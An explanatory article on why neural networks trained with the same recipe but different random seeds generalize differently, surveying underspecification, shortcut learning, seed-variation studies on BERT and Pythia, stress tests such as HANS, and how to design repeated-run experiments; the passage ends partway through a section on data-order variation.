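# Why identically trained neural networks generalize differently, and what one trained model can show

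## How one training recipe can produce different models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. If the same network is trained twice on the same data with the same settings, and only the random numbers differ, the two models usually get almost the same score on a standard test. But on inputs unlike the training data, one may do well where the other fails. This matters because researchers often study a single trained model and draw conclusions about a whole type of model, since training a large model is expensive and examining a finished one is fairly cheap.

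### Training, and where chance comes in

A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs receives each photograph as a list of numbers. Layers of simple units multiply these numbers by the weights, add up the products and pass the results forward, and the last layer produces a label. The weights start out random, so the first labels are guesses. The training program then takes a small random batch of photographs with known labels and computes a *loss* (a number that grows as the labels get worse). It calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each step relies on a random batch. Language models typically go through two rounds of it, a long *pretraining* on broad data and then a shorter *fine-tuning*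 on a particular task.

A training *recipe* specifies everything about this procedure except its random choices: the data, the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (what the loss measures), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) and the settings. A *run* is one complete execution of a recipe, and an *instance* is the trained model it produces. The *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices.

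Random choices enter training at several points. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the initial weights, the order of the training examples, data augmentation (random changes to each example, such as flipping a photograph) and random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off some units at each step. The hardware adds a little more randomness, because a parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. In one test, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Experimenters can turn this hardware variation on or off, but they can't control it with a random seed.

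These differences barely show in ordinary test scores. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 4,000 fairly long training runs of an image classifier, differing only in their initial weights, had test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.158%.

### What a test score measures

Before training, developers usually split their data at random and hold one part back for testing. The score on that part is an *in-distribution* result because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. It is a good guide to how the model will do on new data from that source. Because any test set is finite, part of the gap between two runs' scores is due to chance in which examples the set contains. *Distribution-wise variance* is the variance between runs in true error on the whole distribution, which excludes that chance effect.

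An *out-of-distribution* test draws its examples from a different source, such as photographs from another camera or patients from another hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token visible in the image, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's overall pneumonia rate. The in-distribution score accurately measured performance on scans from the original hospitals, but not skill at seeing pneumonia. A *stress test* is an evaluation designed to expose such problems by separating models that score alike on an ordinary test set.

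### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released as a preprint in 2020. They call the full procedure of training and validating a model a "pipeline", roughly a recipe plus its test. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that all do equally well on the test. Underspecification is therefore a property of the recipe, not of any single model trained with it. In a plainer account for Google's research blog, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe it as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces.

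Their epidemic example needs no neural network at all. The simplest model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). It has two parameters. β is the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes each day by

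βSI − I/D.

Early on, S is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is the same for β = 0.5 and D = 5 (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3) as for β = 0.4 and D = 10 (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3). Starting from one infected person per 100,000, both settings give about 20 per 100,000 on day 10 and about 400 on day 20, so nobody could tell from case counts over those weeks which setting is right.

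What happens afterwards depends on a different combination, the product βD, which is the number of people each infected person infects at the outset. Infections stop rising when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). Putting the two products into the formulas that Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives for the peak and the final size gives:

| | β = 0.5, D = 5 | β = 0.4, D = 10 |
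|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| βD | 2.5 | 4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 40% |
| Share ever infected | 89% | 98% |

In a city of a million people, that is the difference between roughly 230,000 and 400,000 infected at once. Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not help, because both settings predict those days well too. More early data of the same kind would not help either, at least with realistic noise in the counts. A different kind of information would help, such as clinical records of how long patients stay infectious. Without it, a program that fits β and D by gradient descent will stop at whichever well-fitting pair it reaches first, which depends on its starting guess, just as the network that training produces depends on the seed.

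Both settings fit well, which distinguishes underspecification from more familiar problems. Ordinary testing catches a model that is too crude for its data, because it scores poorly on the training examples, and one that has overfitted, in effect memorizing those examples, because it scores poorly on held-out ones. D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment, where pursuing a high score itself leads to the wrong rule. If the city closed its schools in week four, both forecasts above would be wrong, because the model has no term for school closures. When the recipe is underspecified, some high-scoring instances may be fine and others not, and the score doesn't show which. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing little more than the seed changed stress-test results in every field they tried, from medical imaging to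 language.

### Why networks have so many near-equal solutions

Some differences between identically trained networks don't affect what they compute. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^55109 such rearrangements for ResNet50, a common image network. Chance alone decides which one a training run reaches. Two networks can therefore have entirely different weights and still compute the same thing, so comparing weights directly is close to useless.

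A better way to compare two instances is to rearrange one's units to match the other's, then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss along that line minus the average loss at its two ends. Ainsworth and colleagues reduced this barrier to zero for two networks trained independently on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. This is evidence that instances are often more similar than their raw weights suggest, but they may still give different answers, because the barrier measures only average loss.

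Identically trained networks can also behave differently because the training data don't determine a single solution. A large network has far more weights than its data can pin down, much as the equation x + y = 1 cannot pin down both x and y. The data also often contain several cues that work equally well. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes. A network can use shape, which is the intended rule, or location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules pass the in-distribution test. A rule that passes this test but fails once the accidental cue is removed is called a *shortcut*.

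A model with two weights shows how chance can decide between cues. Its output is w₁ × shape + w₂ × location, and in training the two cues always have the same value, 1 for a star and 0 for a moon. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. Because the cues are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). When shown a star in a moon's place, with shape 1 and location 0, the first model outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.2, so they disagree if any output above 0.5 counts as a star.

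An architecture can favour one of the available rules so strongly that every run learns it. The standard fully connected network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on the stars and moons learned the location rule, and they note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have taken that shortcut. Ambiguous data make divergence between runs possible, but whether it happens has to be tested for each recipe. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that picking the model with the best in-distribution performance cannot select for out-of-distribution performance without further assumptions.

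### Accuracy, answers and mechanism

Calling two models "the same" can mean that they have the same accuracy, give the same answers to particular inputs, or produce those answers by the same *mechanism*, the internal computation that produces a behaviour. They can be the same in one of these senses and different in another. One small task, "exclusive or" (XOR), is enough to show this. The model receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if exactly one of them is 1.

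*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points, 25 for each of the four possible inputs to XOR. It considers only linear classifiers, which separate yes from no with a straight line. No straight line can get more than three of the four inputs right. There are four ways to get three right, each with a different input wrong. The four resulting classifiers all have 75% accuracy, but any two of them have a *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which two instances give different answers, of 50%.

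When two instances disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two instances with 2% error each can disagree on at most 4% of the test inputs. Highly accurate models must therefore agree on most inputs from the distribution they were tested on, but they may disagree much more often on unfamiliar inputs.

Two networks can solve XOR perfectly, and so agree on every input, but compute it in different ways. One might compute "at least one, and not both." The other might compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first." Switching off the part of the first network that detects "both" would make it answer yes to (1, 1). The second network has no such part. This difference matters when people want to explain a decision or edit a model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, cite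 two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction on every data point, although the explanation for one was based on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

Mechanism is also the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers look for it in a model's *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input, and in its *circuits*, sets of components and connections that together carry out an identified computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then enumerated the candidate explanations. Several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm passed the field's usual causal tests. If one tiny network has several incompatible explanations, finding different explanations for two networks does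 not prove that their mechanisms differ.

### From one instance to its recipe

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, meaning one trained set of weights, and the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers have reported on BERT, a language model from Google. Because pretraining is expensive, most published results on such models rest on a few publicly released sets of weights, and a finding about one of these artifacts may not hold for the procedure in general. To let people check, Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new instances that differed only in initial weights and data order. Each took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips, which partly explains why this was not done routinely. The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025)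 examines what a statistically significant difference between two models can mean if two versions of the same model, trained with different random seeds, can also differ significantly.

Suppose a share p of all the runs of a recipe would produce some property, such as reliance on a shortcut or a particular circuit. Finding the property in one instance proves that the recipe can produce it, but is very weak evidence about p. By the usual 95% standard, one positive case rules out only values of p below 5%, whereas 25 out of 25 would rule out values below about 89%. A researcher with one instance can narrow the range further only by using other knowledge, such as that the property hardly varied between runs of similar recipes.

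Researchers often can't get more instances of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points to a few families of language models that they can use, such as Pythia and OLMo 2. It adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because particular research and commercial interests determine which models are trained.

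## Choosing which sources of randomness to vary

A researcher who can do more training runs has to decide what to vary between them. Each choice samples a different population of models, and a result that holds throughout one population may not hold in another.

| What changes between runs | Population sampled | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | Runs that share one data order | Whether the result depends on the starting weights |
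| Data order only | Runs that share one set of starting weights | Whether the result depends on the data order |
| Both | All runs of the recipe | How often the recipe gives the result |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained instance | How often fine-tuning that instance gives the result |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | All runs of the two-stage recipe | How often the whole procedure gives the result |

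Repeating only the fine-tuning takes the least compute for language models, but it makes it easy to overclaim. Suppose twenty fine-tuned copies of one pretrained BERT all rely on the same shortcut. BERT's architecture and data may favour that shortcut in general, or it may come from an accident in the one pretraining run that all twenty share. More fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model wouldn't show which explanation is right.

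Changing the initial weights and the data order together gives the fairest sample of the models a training recipe can produce, but it can't show which of the two caused a difference between models. To find out, a researcher has to vary them one at a time or train a full grid that pairs every set of initial weights with every data order. Changing the data-order seed can also change the training sequences themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) notes that this happens with its software, which shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

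### How training amplifies small changes

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They did 100 runs for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The choice of source made almost no difference. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points with new initial weights, 0.25 with new data orders, and 0.22 with only the hardware's small calculation differences. In each case, two runs disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images.

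To explain this, they looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, one network had 41% accuracy and the other 31%. Both ended near 90%, but across 100 such runs the disagreement rate was 10.6%, almost as high as the 10.7% with entirely new weights. Training seems to amplify even the smallest change until the networks differ about as much as they would with entirely new weights. The exception was MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where one-bit changes produced about half the usual disagreement. A linear model, which has no hidden layer, didn't amplify the change, and its test predictions stayed the same.

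Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report something similar for language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They averaged the outputs of several models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Varying either the data order or the initial weights gave most of the benefit of varying both.

These experiments measured the total amount of variation on ordinary test data, so they do not show whether a particular out-of-distribution behaviour, such as reliance on one shortcut, depends more on the starting weights or on the data order.

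### When in training a small change matters

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked when in training a disturbance stops mattering. They partly trained a network, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with the same random choices. Any difference between the finished networks therefore came from that change. They measured this difference mainly by the loss barrier between the two networks.

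For a small image network, changing a single weight in one of two copies at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between them. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Rearranging the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. This suggests that the two copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still lower the barriers.

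This seems to conflict with another of Summers and Dinneen's experiments. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and introduced randomness only after that, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the randomness had been there from the start. But their models kept receiving different random choices until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything the same. The studies also used different measures, accuracy for Summers and Dinneen and the loss barrier for Kwok and colleagues. A researcher who saves money by branching several runs from one partly trained model may therefore see the usual spread in accuracy and still miss solutions that training from scratch would have reached.

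Fine-tuning is usually far more stable than training from scratch, because it starts from pretrained weights. More pretraining doesn't always make it more stable, though. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned one of the MultiBERTs from checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. So we can't assume that fine-tuning a heavily pretrained model will give nearly the same result each time.

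### Why fixing the seed does not fix the outcome

The result of a run depends on rounding in the hardware as well as on the seed. Changing the hardware or the number of processors can change the rounding, and training can amplify that difference just as it amplifies a one-bit change. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that 24 used a single fixed seed. Bethard points out that TensorFlow, a widely used training library, has a history of giving different results from the same seed, which weakens the argument researchers sometimes make that fixing the seed aids replication.

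In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters (adjustable values), using the original seeds, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of the original 32. They were studying subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference, such as a favourite animal, by training on number sequences the other model wrote. Preferences generally pass most easily between copies of the same model. Between the original and the rerun, they passed only about as well as between models trained on data in different orders.

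A second rerun used a newer version of the software and diverged further. The researchers later discovered that this version lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) on a different schedule, even though the nominal settings were the same.

Researchers can often force the hardware to calculate in a fixed order. In Summers and Dinneen's test, this made the operations about 15% slower. A fixed order helps with debugging and with checking someone else's work, but an exact rerun only produces the same trained network again, so it adds no information about the training recipe.

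### Nested designs

When training has two stages, a researcher can do several fine-tuning runs from each of several pretraining runs. This *nested* design shows how much of the variation comes from each stage. The invented example below has three fine-tuning runs from each of four pretraining runs. Each score is the percentage correct on a stress test.

| Pretraining run | Fine-tuning 1 | Fine-tuning 2 | Fine-tuning 3 | Average | Variance within the row |
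|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 7 |
| B | 52 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 3 |
| C | 57 | 52 | 59 | 56 | 13 |
| D | 68 | 67 | 69 | 68 | 1 |

Models in the same row share their pretraining, so the differences between them come from fine-tuning. The average variance within a row is (7 + 3 + 13 + 1)/4 = 6, which estimates the fine-tuning variance.

The four row averages have a variance of 60. This includes a third of the fine-tuning variance, 6/3 = 2, because each average is taken over three scores. Subtracting it leaves 58 for pretraining. The total variance is 58 + 6 = 64, so pretraining accounts for 58/64, or about 91%.

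Someone who had only pretraining run D, with scores of 67, 68 and 69, might have concluded that the recipe reliably scores about 68, while someone with only run B would have said 50. Treating the twelve scores as independent would also understate the uncertainty. Their average is 59, with a standard error (the typical error of such an average) of √(58/4 + 6/12), or about 3.9 points, but the usual formula for twelve independent scores gives only 2.1.

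By the same formula, unlimited fine-tuning runs from these four pretrained models would reduce the standard error only to 3.8, while four more pretraining runs, with three fine-tuning runs each, would reduce it to 2.7. Four pretraining runs are also too few to measure the pretraining variance well. If the row averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is about 4 to 29 points.

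Sellam and colleagues used a design of this kind to study gender bias in the MultiBERTs. They trained five classifiers on each of their 25 pretrained models to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. They measured bias as the correlation between the model's choices and the real share of women and men in each occupation, which ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The classifiers caused some of that variation, but pretraining also contributed substantially, which training five classifiers on one released BERT could not have revealed.

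### Public suites of repeated runs

Most researchers who need repeated pretraining runs use suites that others have released. The MultiBERTs include the most seeds, but only one model size. The PolyPythias add nine new runs at each of five sizes to Pythia, a family of language models that generate text one token at a time. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the PolyPythias, compare them with ten GPT-2 models from the Mistral project and ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024. The checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter models remain unavailable.

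| Suite | Runs | Sizes (parameters) | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One (BERT-Base) | Final for all; 28 earlier ones for 5 runs |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 10 in total | 124M and 355M | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 10 per size, 50 in total | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 154 per run |
| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7B | 21, unreleased |

DataDecide includes OLMo models with a billion parameters that differ in their pretraining data as well as their random initial weights, so a researcher can compare the effects of the two.

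The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. By that measure, one of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs, on 210 billion tokens, used about 70% as much compute as all 50 Pythia runs in the table, on 300 billion tokens each. All ten used about seven times as much as the 50 Pythia runs. This helps to explain why the public suites contain mostly small models.

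Ten seeds is also a small sample. If a property appears in all ten runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 74% of runs would have it. Van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable across seeds, but two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually poor scores. A study that includes these two runs should report its results both with and without them.

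### A defect in the PolyPythias

The PolyPythias release also includes variants of the 160M model meant to separate the two main sources of randomness. Three "weight-seed" models were supposed to have new initial weights and the original data order, and three "data-seed" models were supposed to have the original initial weights and a new data order. Tang and colleagues found that neither group matches its description.

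The weight-seed models have new random weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights are exactly those of the original Pythia-160M, so something reset them. The researchers confirmed that the finished models were trained from the reset weights by checking vocabulary slots that no text uses. Training shrinks the weights in these slots but doesn't otherwise change them, and in the finished models they still pointed in the same direction as at step 1.

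The new weights were discarded, and the evidence indicates that their only trace was the first entry in the optimizer's running record of past gradients (the directions of change that would lower the loss). The three models are therefore reruns of the original with a small disturbance at the start. By the end of training, they were about as far from the original in weight space as the data-seed models were, which fits what *The Butterfly Effect* found about early disturbances.

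The researchers used rare words to check the data order of the data-seed models. The weights for a word stay practically unchanged until the word first appears in training, so early checkpoints show which rare words a model has already been trained on. The data-seed models start from the original weights, as they should, but their data orders don't match those of the runs with the same seed numbers, although the release had claimed they would.

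A study that used the weight-seed models to show that a result holds across new initial weights showed only that it holds under a small disturbance. These models do differ, but not because of new starting weights. Tang and colleagues checked three ordinary 160M runs, which vary both initial weights and data order, and found that these do start from different weights. They also trained two models to replace the faulty ones, using different initial weights and the original data order.

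### Is varying the seed enough?

Bethard objects to comparing two architectures by training each with several seeds and comparing the scores, as 24 of the 85 reviewed papers did. An architecture can produce different models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Varying only the seed gives a "small biased slice" of these models, because every run uses the same settings, which may suit one architecture better than the other.

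This is a good objection to claims about architectures. Kwok and colleagues give it some support. They found that training was more stable with a wider, shallower network or a slower initial rise in the learning rate, so even the amount of variation between seeds depends on the settings. But a recipe includes its settings, so runs that differ only in their seeds are a fair sample of that recipe. Bethard accepts this narrower use and counts measuring a model's sensitivity to the seed as a safe use of seeds.

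Varying the seed can also disprove a broad claim, but it gives weaker support for one. If a circuit appears in only half the runs of one recipe, that is enough to reject the claim that the architecture always produces it. But even if the circuit appears in all 25 runs, another learning rate might prevent it. For the broader claim, Bethard recommends sampling all the settings along with the seed. This does not necessarily require more runs, but some combinations of settings will train badly, and the researcher should decide in advance which of those to count.

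## Testing whether runs generalize differently

The standard way to build a stress test is to find two rules that both fit the training data and collect inputs on which they disagree. The researcher then checks which answers each trained network gives.

### Building a stress test

Much of the early evidence comes from *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or leaves the question open. The model is meant to work out what the sentences mean, including who did what to whom. A shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This often works because entailed pairs in the training data tend to share many words, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*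 notes.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Word-overlap shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook. | The nurse thanked the cook. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | Not entailment | Entailment |
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The nurse ignored everybody. | Not entailment | No answer |

Only the second pair separates the two rules. The first is useful as a control, since an instance that gets it wrong must have some other problem, such as trouble with short, artificial sentences. The third contains new words, so an instance that uses the shortcut has to rely on something else for that pair.

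The rules don't have to agree on all the training data. If they disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs, two models that follow different rules can differ by at most one percentage point in ordinary accuracy, which is easy to overlook. On a test made up only of inputs where the rules disagree, with two possible answers, the model that follows the correct rule would score 100% and the other 0%.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A *stratified* evaluation divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately. A *shifted* evaluation uses inputs from a changed source, such as photographs with simulated snow. A *contrastive* evaluation makes one specific change to an input and checks whether the output responds as it should, as when the nurse and the pilot swap places. Contrastive tests give the clearest evidence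 about which rule a model follows because little else differs between the inputs, whereas a low score on snowy photographs could have many causes.

A stress test designed around the mistakes of a single instance will tend to make that instance look unusually bad. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. For any one instance, they could calculate a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected another instance of the same recipe. It is safer to design the test from the training data, or to leave the instance that shaped it out of the comparison.

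### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

By 2019, researchers had already seen that identically trained networks could generalize differently on artificial tasks. In a 2018 experiment by Weber and colleagues, 50 models all scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one unfamiliar test ranged from near 0% to over 90%. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen tested whether the same would happen with ordinary English and a standard training set. They used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

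McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. The resulting models' accuracy on held-out MNLI sentence pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs, and all 100 were wrong on another 526.

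The stress test was HANS, a dataset that targets three shortcuts. *Lexical overlap* is the shortcut described above. The *subsequence* shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken string of words, and the *constituent* shortcut is to do so whenever the hypothesis forms a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For each shortcut, HANS has five types of sentence pair on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. There are only two answers, entailment or not, so guessing would score 50%.

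| HANS category | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

McCoy and colleagues describe performance as reasonably consistent across runs in every category except lexical overlap pairs on which the shortcut fails. On subsequence pairs where the shortcut fails, performance was consistently poor. Even the best run scored only 14%, far below chance, so every run was applying the shortcut or something very like it.

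The categories also hide a lot of variation. The next table splits the variable category into its five types and adds one type from the supposedly stable constituent category. The example sentences are new but have the same structures as those in HANS, and the correct answer is always "not entailment".

| Type | Example | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The nurse thanked the pilot. → The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
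| Preposition | The nurse near the pilot thanked the cook. → The cook thanked the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook called. → The pilot thanked the cook. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook. → The pilot thanked the cook. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. → The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
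| Embedded under preposition (constituent) | Unless the nurse slept, the pilot left. → The nurse slept. | 14% | 41% | 70% |

Someone who had fine-tuned BERT once and tested it on subject-object swaps could have reported that BERT ignores word order completely, or that it gets 66.2% of such pairs right, the highest score among the 100 instances. Either report would have been accurate, but only about the instance tested. All 100 instances failed on passives, so testing any one of them would have given the right impression.

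A single overall HANS score would have hidden most of this, because raising accuracy on the variable category from 5% to 55% adds only about 8 points to that score. The six category averages have a mean of about 57%, and a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the many nearly equally good solutions that training can reach, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. They also repeated only the fine-tuning, and suspected that repeating the pretraining too would increase the variation.

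### Images, scans and medical records

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests in several fields. For image recognition, they trained ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photograph collection 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, 30 times. The BiT runs differed both in seed and in how they drew the new layer's initial weights, so the training procedure wasn't exactly the same in every run.

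The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which distorts the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest level of distortion.

| | Ordinary test | Pixelation | Contrast | Brightness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
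| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 60.7 (0.3) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 72.3 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between runs depended heavily on the distortion. The ResNet-50 runs differed far more under pixelation than under changed brightness. BiT was more accurate everywhere, and its runs varied less under pixelation but more under changed contrast, so the larger model and its extra data did not reduce the variation in every case.

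The ResNet-50 runs had similar accuracies on ObjectNet, but two runs disagreed on 51% of the images on average. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on about 25%. Some of this increase is expected, because models that are wrong three-quarters of the time have many more chances to make different mistakes. Still, the disagreement shows that similar accuracies are poor evidence that runs behave alike.

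The medical imaging studies each used ten runs that differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. In the study on detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, accuracy varied more between runs on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two runs had nearly the same calibration (how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on the new one. In the study on classifying skin conditions, some runs had larger gaps in performance between skin types than other runs did. Several of the skin-type groups were small, so part of this variation may be sampling noise.

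The 15 health-record models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients. They covered three kinds of recurrent unit (a component that carries information from one time step to the next), with five random seeds for each. On the ordinary test, they scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

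The researchers suspected that the models were using hospital routine as well as physiology. Staff usually order a broad set of blood tests in the morning, for instance, and extra tests at other times for patients who need closer watching. To test this, the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and varied more from one model to another. Two models that differed only in their seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital that checked one of these models for this weakness would have learned little about which patients the other would get wrong.

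### Gender associations and the pretraining seed

In the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, the models rated how similar "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" each were to sentences such as "a doctor is walking". For each occupation, the researchers took the difference between the two ratings, then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. The 100 models had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, although their scores on the task itself (correlations with human ratings) were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

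The other task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Ordinary accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, and the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 across several types of model, so changing only the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of model. Ordinary performance was of little help in finding the less stereotyped models, as the rank correlations between performance and stereotyping were 0.21 and 0.08.

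Pretraining seeds accounted for an estimated 30% of the variance in gender correlation on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task, based on the published F statistics, which compare the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs, but they support McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that repeating only the fine-tuning understates the variation.

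The pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the overall scores of the five copies of BERT-Large differed by up to 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time differed by less, although those models had different sizes, architectures and training data.

D'Amour and colleagues also used this design to repeat the HANS experiment and run other stress tests for language inference. Results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated. An instance that handles word order well may be no better than average with negation or numbers, so one good stress-test result doesn't show that an instance is robust in general.

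### When only the data order changes

These experiments varied the initial weights, either alone or together with the data order. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), the data order was the only source of randomness. The models judged whether two objects in a picture were the same. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of real things) and tested it on the other three.

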